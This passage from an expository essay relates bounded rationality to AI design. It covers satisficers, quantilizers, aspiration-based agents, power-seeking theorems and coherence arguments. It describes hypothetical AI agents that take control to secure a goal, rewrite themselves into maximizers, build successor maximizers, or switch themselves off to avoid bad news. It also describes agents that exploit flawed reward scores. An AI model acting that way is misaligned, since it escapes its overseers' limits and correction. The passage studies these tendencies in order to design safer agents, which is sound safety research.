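for every other program l′ and every n above some size. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V is the worst result in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program may need better hardware to match its rivals, but the factor must not grow as problems become more complex. An exhaustive search usually fails this test if a much faster method exists.

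This standard allows one program to handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline turns out to be T. The first budget that is at least T is less than 2T, and the budgets up to and including it add up to less than 4T. A machine four times as fast finishes them before T, so its answer is at least as good as the one the best program for T could give on the original machine.

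With the mail sorter's three networks, this program runs network A twice and then network C, which would take 11 seconds on the original machine. The faster machine finishes in 2.75 seconds, by which time the original would have completed only network A. When there is no deadline but longer thinking lowers the value of the result, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, and Russell and Subramanian use an aspiration level.

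They speculate that good designs of this kind stay good over a wide range of machine speeds, except on machines so small that every bit matters or powerful enough to compute the exact answer in time. Computers have long been able to solve the diet problem exactly.

### Human heuristics as good programs

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe it, a researcher assumes that a person has a certain set of mental operations, each of which takes time, and looks for the best way to use them. The best heuristic for a situation is

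h* = argmax ( E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] ), over all heuristics h that the brain can carry out

The cost of a heuristic is whatever the person could have achieved by using the same time and attention for something else.

Suppose that each second of thinking lowers the score by one point, and that a person can guess, make a quick check or do a full analysis. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster has the same three options.

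| Method | Value of the result | Person's time | Person's net value | Machine's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60 | 0 s | 60 | 60 |
| Quick check | 80 | 10 s | 70 | 79.9 |
| Full analysis | 100 | 1,000 s | −900 | 90 |

The person should make the quick check, and the machine should do the full analysis. But if the full analysis took 10²⁰ seconds of search, the machine should make the quick check too. So the formula predicts that faster machines will drop some human heuristics and keep others, depending on how quickly the work of the full analysis grows with the size of the problem.

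The formula also offers an explanation of how people guess the next symbol in a sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues of a chooser who simulates the outcome in his head a few times and picks the more frequent result. With one simulation he guesses X 70% of the time, as people do, and is right 58% of the time. Three simulations raise this to 61%. But if a simulation takes one second and guessing takes three, one simulation gives 0.145 correct guesses a second and three give only 0.102. Vul and colleagues found that one simulation is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. People do move towards always choosing the likelier option as the rewards increase, which fits this account, but it doesn't explain why they keep simulating when they could simply remember that X is more common.

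Other evidence is mixed. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their steps matched those of the best strategy only about 55% of the time. When people make judgments such as which way most of a set of dots is moving, they tend to collect more evidence than is worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Their method lets researchers revise the assumed mental limits when a prediction fails, so a good fit after several revisions is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

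One such prediction came from a method that Lieder and colleagues developed to derive the best heuristic automatically from a description of the task and the penalties for thinking. They applied it to a task in which people choose among several bets whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Each payoff is hidden until the person clicks on it. For low stakes and one very likely colour, the method produced a heuristic that nobody had described before. A person using it checks only what each bet pays for the most likely colour and takes the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this heuristic in the situations where it is best.

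Paul Krueger and colleagues later used such methods on a much wider range of risky choices. The methods produced both known heuristics and new ones, and people adapted their strategies to the situation but did not fully exploit it. In a 2022 study, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained neural networks to make decisions while penalizing them for complexity. Networks given information about which attribute of the options mattered most learned to decide by a single attribute. Those given only information about whether each attribute was good or bad learned to weight all the attributes equally. The penalty led the networks to these two strategies, which are among the best-known human heuristics.

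A machine that could see all the payoffs at once would not need the heuristic from the urn task, because calculating every bet's expected value takes only a few dozen multiplications. It would need the heuristic again if it had to pay to learn each payoff, as a firm does when it commissions a survey. Faster processors speed up computation without making such information cheaper.

### Machines with different limits

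Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people think as they do because of three limits. They have only a lifetime to learn in, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents to anyone else. These limits explain why people learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and rely on language and teaching. Machines with other limits should therefore think differently.

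People learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. The training data for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud. One computer can also copy what it has learned directly to another, without using language.

People set subgoals because they cannot plan to the end. Go experts found some moves by the new AI programs alien, and Griffiths explains that these moves serve no subgoal a human could recognize. The program plays them because they slightly improve its expected result many moves later.

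The best way to solve a Rubik's cube depends on how much memory the solver has. People can solve any cube in around 50 moves with a few dozen to a few hundred memorized sequences, which fit in a short booklet. Every cube has a solution of at most 20 moves, but these shortest solutions have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. With one byte for each of the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, such a table would need 43 million terabytes, so computers need a compromise too. In 1997 the computer scientist Richard Korf found shortest solutions by combining search with much smaller tables. One of them recorded how many moves each of the 88 million arrangements of the corner pieces needs, so the search could abandon any sequence with too few moves left to solve the corners.

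Griffiths expects machines to resemble people when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe, which has little power, a slow connection to Earth and only its own observations to learn from. Self-driving cars also have to decide within a fixed time, however fast their processors are.

A machine can also pick up human habits without having the limits that people have. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, note that systems trained on human data take on its biases. Griffiths's argument is about what would suit a machine, but training on human text may produce something else. This problem does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself.

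### Stored rules or search?

A trained network can store good responses to the situations it expects, or it can contain a procedure that searches for a good response when it needs one. Stored responses take up memory, and search takes time. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed when training would produce a network that searches. They called a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for the options that score highest on an objective represented inside it.

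They argued that varied environments favour search. A network that has to solve a few mazes can memorize the routes, but for a million mazes, a method for finding a way out is more compact. A preference for simple programs favours search for the same reason, while a penalty on running time favours stored rules. Their argument was theoretical, and at the time there was little evidence about what trained networks do.

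Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual tree search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the network's own move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they altered the activity on the squares involved in that later move, the network often no longer chose the right first move. So the network looks ahead in at least some positions, but these results do not show that it compares many lines of play, as a tree search does.

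A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, learned something similar. Researchers found that it solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network often makes pointless moves at the start of a puzzle, and makes fewer of them when it gets this extra time. Each move reduced its reward, so the network had apparently learned to give up some reward for more time to compute.

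Researchers have found both search-like planning and collections of rules in language models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhyming words before it writes the line that will end with one of them. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that several language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, each recognizing a pattern such as an answer within a certain range. The models had not learned the method children learn at school, although it is much shorter to describe. Evidently, something besides a preference for simple programs affects what training finds.

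### Do current models match their effort to the problem?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text, called the reasoning trace, roughly measures how much computation a model uses on a question. A resource-rational model would continue reasoning only where more thinking helps.

Models do use more computation on harder questions. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, decided which online posts to moderate. The questions had no correct answers and were all about the same length, and the researchers had set their difficulty in advance. The models wrote longer reasoning traces on the harder questions, and people also took longer on them. The models may merely have learned from their training data that hard questions come with long answers.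 The new task makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A model can use more computation on hard questions and still allocate it poorly. *Think How to Think* (2025) found that reasoning lengthened a model's output by a similar factor, around 400%, on easy and difficult tasks, but improved accuracy by 22.4% on the difficult tasks and only 5.3% on the easy ones. In its wrong answers to hard problems, the model also often repeated its reasoning in loops.

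Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates noticing that a problem is hard from deciding how much more work to do on it. In a set of visual puzzles, models produced longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failures, while the models' failures were longer than their successes. People seem to give up on a puzzle when they aren't getting anywhere, whereas models keep going. The pattern was similar in an intuitive reasoning task but not in a relational one, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models.

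A model that keeps trying when its chances are small is not necessarily making a mistake, because it loses nothing if training rewards correct answers and does not penalize length. A person who keeps trying gives up time for other things, so by Lieder and Griffiths's formula the person and the model should stop at different points. But such training ignores what the computation costs whoever pays for it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes recent work that applies resource-rational principles to training language models.

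Users can set some models to low, medium or high effort, but this may have little effect on how well a model matches its effort to the problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two open models from OpenAI on six reasoning tasks. Changing the setting did not change how closely the models' effort followed human effort. An earlier critique, which the paper responds to, found that the setting made almost no difference to accuracy in five of six tasks. If so, the extra thinking in those five tasks was wasted.

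AI agents that work on software can waste effort by reading too much. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that had to replace one icon on a website with another that was already there. It spent several minutes rereading the icon library and the site's structure before changing two lines. They measure such waste by

redundancy = (actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

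so an agent that spends five times what it needs to has a redundancy of 4.

Yin and Feng propose that an agent should estimate what a task needs, try the smallest plan that might work, and read more only if its work fails a check. The agent starts small and expands, like the program that handles any deadline. On 121 simulated edits, this cut the cost by 85% compared with the strongest ordinary method that also completed every task, and by 16% compared with a method that already adapted to the task. They designed the simulation to measure ways of working, so these figures are weak evidence of how wasteful real agents are. A test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a real software project showed the same waste in a milder form.

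### Who finds the best program?

Simon's house seller could have calculated the best acceptance price for each day, but only with more knowledge than she had. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raises a similar objection to all theories that define rationality as the best use of limited resources. Collins explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Rationality for Mortals* that Gigerenzer argues optimizing under constraints can be harder than optimizing without them, so a theory meant to be more realistic requires even more cognitive power. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer propose to study simple heuristics that work well in particular environments.

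Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the optimization problem themselves, because evolution, learning and upbringing have mostly solved it already. A person facing a decision only has to apply a simple rule. Training does the same for machines. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games were a large one-time computation that improved every move it made afterwards. If finding a good program takes a billion steps and the program then makes a billion decisions, the search adds only one step per decision on average.

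Gigerenzer's alternative also has a regress problem. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, points out that an agent with many heuristics has to decide which one to use, which can lead to an endless series of decisions about how to decide. In both theories, the regress ends if some process outside the decision has already settled which method to use.

The reply shows that an agent can have a good program without calculating which is best, but not that its program is the best one. Lieder and Griffiths accept that, because evolution and learning are limited too, people's heuristics will not be perfectly resource-rational. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for programs more complex than their mail sorter's. Training usually improves a network in small steps, so it can miss better programs that are very different from the network's current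 one.

Gigerenzer's followers also argue that simple rules can beat complex methods even when computation is unlimited. Suppose a shop wants to forecast average weekly sales of a new product, and sales vary by about 10 units from week to week. After four weeks, the average so far has an expected squared error of 10² / 4 = 25. A rule that ignores these data and assumes the new product will sell as well as the old one might be off by 3 units, a squared error of 9. This rule has the lower expected error until the shop has twelve weeks of data.

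Faster processors would not help the shop, but better use of what it knows would. If it knows that new products typically differ from old ones by about 3 units, it can combine the two estimates, which reduces the expected squared error after four weeks to

(9 × 25) / (9 + 25) ≈ 6.6

So this simple rule beats a method that uses only the data, but not one that uses the data and the background knowledge together.

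Fu and Sridharan (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* that calculations of this kind assume too much, because Simon's theory concerns situations in which nobody knows the possible states and outcomes in advance, so the optimal solution is ill-defined. Their household assistant uses simple heuristics to work out which object a person means, and asks when it is unsure. In a simulated home, it did better than systems that relied on language models, though it used one itself. This was a narrow test in which the assistant had to learn each user's habits from a few observations, which favours simple rules.

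Their argument about unknown outcomes is a more serious problem for bounded optimality, because the definition depends on E, the set of situations the machine may face. Someone has to specify E, and the best program for one set may do poorly on another. KataGo, for example, trained against copies of itself and then lost to a weak player unlike them.

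## Is a satisficer different from a maximizer that pays for its thinking?

Simon's satisficer stops searching once it finds a good enough option, even if it would prefer a better one. Writers on AI safety often have in mind an agent whose goals are fully met once an outcome reaches its threshold. More computing power affects these two agents very differently.

### Search as one more cost

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of how people search. His example was a person buying a used car, who has to look at cars to learn what is on offer. Stigler assumed that the buyer keeps looking until another look would cost more than it is likely to gain him. On this account, stopping early is optimal, and a satisficer is just a maximizer that counts the cost of searching.

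In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle" of utility maximization. He accepted the mathematics, which also gives the seller in his own house-selling example her best price. But he objected that Stigler's buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for the buyer to find the best choice.

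A simple case shows how much is at stake. Suppose that options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that an agent sees them one at a time, and that each look costs c. If the agent has found an option worth t, another look will beat it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when it does. Another look is therefore worth

(1 − t)² / 2

The agent should keep looking while this is more than c, so its best rule is to accept the first option above

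t = 1 − √(2c)

It then needs 1/(1 − t) looks on average.

| Cost of a look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Value minus cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 71 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9986 | 707 | 0.9993 | 0.9986 |

When looking takes a hundredth of the resources, the agent examines ten times as many options and ends up ten times closer to the best possible value. In every row it accepts the first option that is good enough, but by the last row its choices are almost the same as a maximizer's. Faster computation has this effect only if looking consists mostly of computation, since a faster processor does not shorten the drive to see a car.

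The rule works only if the agent sets the right threshold. If each look subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, an agent that insisted on 0.99 would need 100 looks on average and lose 1 in total, more than its option was worth. An agent that kept its threshold at 0.5 would get an option worth 0.75 on average, however small the deduction became. To calculate the best threshold, the agent has to know the deduction per look and how the values are distributed.

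The table suggests how a chooser with adapting aspirations could match an optimizer in the long run, as Simon conceded it might. The best threshold equals the average value it yields minus the cost of looking, so an agent that searches many times could set its aspiration level to its average net result so far. Suppose each look costs 0.01 and the agent starts with a level of 0.5. Its searches then bring 0.73 on average. If it raises its level to 0.73, they bring 0.83, and two more adjustments bring the average to 0.859, which is the optimum. The agent never has to learn how the values are spread, but it has to measure costs and values on one scale, and it needs many similar searches to learn from, which a firm choosing the site of its only factory doesn't have.

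The difference between satisficing and maximizing need not shrink smoothly either. Suppose that nearly all options have values between 0 and 0.5, but one in a billion is worth 1. If each look subtracts 0.0001 from the agent's final score, the agent does best to accept the first option worth at least 0.49. If the deduction becomes ten thousand times smaller, that threshold rises only to 0.4999. But once the deduction falls below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the agent does better to hold out for the rare option, and it rejects everything it used to accept. Someone who had watched the agent only at larger deductions would not have predicted this. If the rare option is like Dantzig's vinegar, which scored well only because the data were wrong, the agent was safer with the larger deduction because it would probably have stopped searching before finding that option.

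### Putting the threshold in the goal

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that giving an AI a limited goal, such as making only nine paperclips, is a weak safeguard against it taking far more resources than the goal seems to require. Armstrong's satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

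Armstrong distinguished this agent from one whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips. Readers of his post pointed out how differently the two treat gambles:

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected value if only the first nine count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 paperclips for certain | 20 | 9 |
| 90% chance of a trillion, otherwise none | 900 billion | 8.1 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of a trillion | 1,000 | 0.000000009 |

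A maximizer that values every paperclip picks the 90% gamble. Armstrong's satisficer would accept any of the three, because each has an expected value above nine. The agent with capped utility takes the certain 20, but it is also a maximizer, with an unusual utility function. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) likewise links Simon's satisficing to expected utility maximization with a step-like utility function, although Simon's satisficer still preferred more to less.

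Capping the utility function limits how many paperclips the agent tries to make, but not how hard it tries to be sure it has made them. Suppose it has made nine but thinks there is a 10% chance it made a mistake and has none, and that each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount is worth 0.81 paperclips, the second 0.081, and so on. If the effort of a recount is equivalent to losing 0.001 paperclips, the agent stops after three. If the effort is a thousandth of that, it stops after six, so easy recounts alone do little harm. The more serious worry is that a very capable agent may have other easy ways to remove doubt, such as making sure nobody can ever take the paperclips away. One reader replied that trying to seize control arouses opposition and may fail, so a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests. Which is safer for the agent depends on how capable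 it is.

### Satisficers that become maximizers

Armstrong's main argument concerns an agent that can rewrite itself. If U is the agent's utility function, then in general

E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. (The exception is a world in which others punish agents for being maximizers.) If the satisficer's own plan for reaching its target is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, then the easy way to reach the target is to become a maximizer and let the maximizer do the work. An agent that cannot change its own code could build a separate maximizer, which might carry on after the satisficer had reached its target.

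A reader asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough would bother. Another answered with an example in which it is not. Sally, who has a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

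which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself before the coin toss. She would not have to if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, but in this case the only strategy that meets her target is the maximizer's.

Armstrong overstates his result by using the word "want" in his title. His satisficer is indifferent between all plans that meet its target, and becoming a maximizer is only one of them. Its behaviour therefore depends on which of these plans it considers first, a gap that Simon acknowledged in his own theory in 1955. Armstrong does show that a threshold doesn't rule out drastic plans. Adding a rule can also backfire. One commenter on the post concludes that a satisficer forbidden to let its expected utility fall back below the threshold would blind itself or switch itself off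 so that no bad news could reach it.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Another argument doesn't rely on self-modification. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in some order. Dying is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives in the other four.

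A player who doesn't maximize has a similar tendency:

| Decision rule | Orders in which he may die | Chance of dying in those orders | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 2 | 100% | 1 in 3 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 4 | 50% | 1 in 3 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 33% | 1 in 3 |
| Always goes left | 6 | 100% | Always |

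Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, turned this counting into a theorem. They call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if swapping the values of outcomes can turn a preference for A into a preference for B. Suppose that swapping values in any assignment that makes the agent favour A can produce n different assignments that make it favour B, and that no two starting assignments produce the same one. Then at least n times as many assignments make the agent favour B as make it favour A. For the maximizer in Pac-Man, A is dying, B is surviving and n is 2.

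The theorem applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, as long as B offers enough outcomes that match those in A. Turner's post about the paper *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* lists satisficers, as he had defined them, among its designs. Surviving counts as seeking power here because a living player has more options than a dead one. The player who always goes left is the exception, because changing his values never changes what he does.

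Replacing a maximizer with a satisficer therefore does not remove the tendency. But a player who picks outcomes at random survives just as often on average, so the tendency need not involve a drive to survive. The theorem counts possible goals, so it predicts what a particular AI will do only to the extent that the AI's goal resembles one drawn at random from them. Actual goals may differ from a random draw, because developers try to choose goals that people would approve of and training has its own biases. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that such theorems do not establish the strong claim about power that arguments for existential risk require.

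Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results do not prove that people will build dangerous agents, but they expect the tendency to seek power to grow with capability. They illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, whichever items earn it points. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will leave to fetch a sword if the sword earns more than the key in the first room. On this view, current systems seldom seek power in the real world because they cannot yet carry out the plans that would require it.

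### Quantilizers

Some researchers have designed agents that stop short of the maximum. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of its options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to make satisficing precise.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which might give the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q, and picks one of them with probability

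Q(a) = D(a) / q

All other actions get probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If C(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · C(a)

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as an agent that follows D, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

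Suppose an agent has to make money on the stock market, and one in a million of the plans that people would choose causes a crash costing others €1 billion. The expected harm from such crashes is €1,000 if a person picks the plan, at most €10,000 if a top-10% quantilizer does, and at most €100,000 if a top-1% quantilizer does. If a plan that causes a crash is the most profitable, a maximizer will always choose it. The designers of a quantilizer only need to know that people rarely choose harmful plans, not which plans those are. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

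Quantilizers also address Armstrong's objection. Building a maximizer is a good way to reach a target, but if people almost never do it, a quantilizer will almost never do it either.

If the agent draws its options at random from D, the threshold rule for searching is a quantilizer. The agent takes the first option above its threshold, so it picks from the top fraction q of D, in proportion to each option's probability under D, after 1/q looks on average. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under D, which is about 7 times when each look subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility and 71 times when it subtracts 0.0001. An agent that sets its threshold by the amount each look subtracts loses this protection as that amount shrinks. Designers who want to keep the protection have to fix q themselves and accept that the agent will ignore better options it could easily find.

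The limit on harm is only as good as the base distribution. If one person in a hundred would choose a disastrous plan, a top-1% quantilizer might choose it every time. If nobody would think of a good plan, the quantilizer won't find one. The limit also weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. If some harm requires a particular choice at each of ten steps, a top-10% quantilizer may be 10¹⁰ times as likely to cause it as an agent that samples from the base distribution. The agent could avoid this by picking one whole plan at the start, but that would require a base distribution over whole plans.

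Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its measured score suggests. Suppose half of the actions people take have a hidden benefit of X and the other half have a hidden harm of X. People then do fine on average, however large X is. But if the harmful half scores higher on the measure the agent can see, a top-50% quantilizer will pick only harmful actions and lose X every time. Carey showed that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

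Carey also trained agents on three tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot earned points for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to hop along. Agents trained to maximize the scores exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents. But in two of the three, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than agents that imitated the human players. One of these was a pinball game, the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey suggests that training errors can undermine the guarantee, because the agent sees only a sample of the human play and copies it imperfectly.

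Language model training uses a related idea. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong post about quantilizers, points out that training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. This penalty is weaker than a quantilizer's limit because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the standard form, a model that always does something the original did once in a million times incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 14 units. One writer in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train an actual quantilizer is an open problem.

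### Agents with aspirations instead of utilities

A quantilizer still ranks its actions by a utility function, which may be wrong. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a project that tries to design agents without a utility function. Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describe the resulting agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024).

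The user gives this agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. For a shopping trip, the set could be ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent has to make its expected totals fall inside the set. It gains nothing by getting more fruit or spending less.

A case with one quantity shows how the agent works. Suppose that it should end the week with ten apples on average. For each action, it calculates the lowest and highest average total that it could still reach afterwards. If it visits the corner shop, it can still end up with anything from 4 to 12 apples, so it can simply go. If it orders in bulk, it will end up with 20 to 30, which is too many. It may still order in bulk occasionally, if it balances this with an action such as waiting, which leaves a range of 0 to 8. Ordering with probability 1/6 and waiting with probability 5/6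 gives

1/6 × 20 + 5/6 × 8 = 10

The agent then remembers its new target, 20 after ordering or 8 after waiting, and repeats the procedure at the next step.

The bulk order also shows a weakness, because results can average ten without ever being ten. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent favour actions that make the total less variable. The procedure usually leaves several suitable actions to choose from, so designers can add safety criteria without giving up the target.

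One of these criteria, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given position if it tried. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open. An agent that prefers low values avoids positions with many options, which Turner and Tadepalli's agents tend towards. Their theorem does not directly cover such an agent, because its choices do not depend on expected utility alone. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any safety measure, because that would bring back the dangers of optimization. Their agent instead picks actions at random, with safer ones more likely.

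The guarantee that the agent meets its aspirations holds only if the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, always sees which state the world is in, and never returns to a state it has left. Someone also has to choose an aspiration set in which every result is acceptable, and a modest-looking request can still require drastic means if there is no gentle way to meet it.

To find out which totals it can reach, the agent must also work out some extreme policies. In the apple example, these are the policies that would bring it the fewest and the most apples, although it need not follow either. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but even a simply described world can have too many transitions to list. The agent would then have to learn approximate versions of the extreme policies. Dima and colleagues report that early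 experiments with a single quantity suggest this is workable, but errors in the learned policies would make the guarantee approximate too.

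## Would a capable but limited agent still behave like a maximizer?

An agent can behave like a maximizer without ever calculating an expected utility. Computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expect capable agents to behave this way because inconsistent preferences waste resources, which would give developers, competitors and the agent itself reasons to remove the inconsistencies. This process would end in coherence, meaning preferences and beliefs consistent enough for one utility function and one set of probabilities to describe them.

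*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that systems with goals will try to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and write them as utility functions. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will appear unless somebody counteracts them. Another is a drive to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that most goals need matter and computation, and that more of both usually helps. If he is right, people could foresee some dangerous behaviour without knowing an AI's design or goal.

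### The money pump

The simplest inconsistency is a circle of preferences. In Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean exploits a job candidate who has such a circle. To see how one might arise, suppose that the dean can offer these three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $60,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $64,000 |
| C | Assistant professor | $68,000 |

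The candidate takes the grander title when the salaries differ by less than $5,000, and the higher salary otherwise. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

She starts with contract A. The dean offers to exchange it for C for $20, and she agrees because she prefers C. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

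Her rule is a sensible shortcut of the kind Simon described, because it spares her from working out what a title is worth. If she valued each step in rank above assistant professor at $3,000, A would be worth $66,000 to her, B $67,000 and C $68,000. The circle would disappear, because ranking options by a single number always puts them in a consistent order.

In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro claims that any agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. He defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility must somewhere be following a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse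 than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

### Looking optimal to a weaker observer

Yudkowsky allows that a capable agent may make mistakes. He calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict where the agent will go wrong. Many share prices, for example, turn out to have been too high, but most investors could not have said beforehand which ones.

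AlphaZero certainly makes mistakes, but a chess amateur watching it cannot point to a better move. She also cannot predict every move it makes, or she could play as well as it does. She can still predict that it will beat her. In the same way, people would forecast a very capable agent's results from its goal, without knowing how it will achieve them.

The same reasoning applies to coherence. Shah (2018) summarizes it in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* before criticizing what others infer from it. If people could notice an inconsistency in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could notice it too. The agent might leave the inconsistency because fixing it isn't worth the trouble, but then people should not expect to be able to exploit it.

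Simon thought that, outside simple situations, nobody could predict a mind's choices without knowing what information it has, how it represents the problem and what algorithms it uses. Yudkowsky claims that an observer can predict an agent's results without knowing any of this if the agent is much better than the observer at the task. Simon was mostly writing about choices, not results, so both could be right.

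The Go program KataGo is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim, because a person who had learned the cyclic attack knew in advance that the program would misjudge the ring of stones. So an agent can be much stronger than an observer on average and still not be efficient relative to that observer. However, the researchers needed a computer to find the weakness, and they could practise against a fixed copy of the program. Weaknesses might stay hidden for longer in an agent that nobody can practise against.

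### Does all behaviour maximize something?

Shah accepts most of this argument and objects to what people infer from it. Knowing that an agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function tells us nothing about what it will do, because some function fits any behaviour at all. For an agent whose rule for acting is known, the function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the rule chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

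The agent scores 1 on this function at every step, and an agent that ever acted differently would score less. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes the function, nobody can exploit it, and it has no use for resources or power.

The dean's victim could defend herself in this way too. She might say that she values having C right after A, B right after C, and A right after B, so the $60 bought her three things she wanted. An outsider who saw only her trades could not prove her wrong.

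Shah argues that a robot that twitches, though it hardly seems intelligent, might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, so an argument that relies on it is no longer purely mathematical.

The argument therefore needs the further premise that the agent cares about outcomes and not about the sequence of its own actions. Some defenders of the coherence argument think training makes this premise true. They argue that if training grades an agent on results, an agent that wastes resources on circular trades gets worse grades, so training will remove its preference for such trades. This seems right for a program like AlphaZero, whose training rewards only the result of the game. It is less clearly right for a language model that has learned mostly by predicting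 text, although developers now also train such models on whether they complete tasks.

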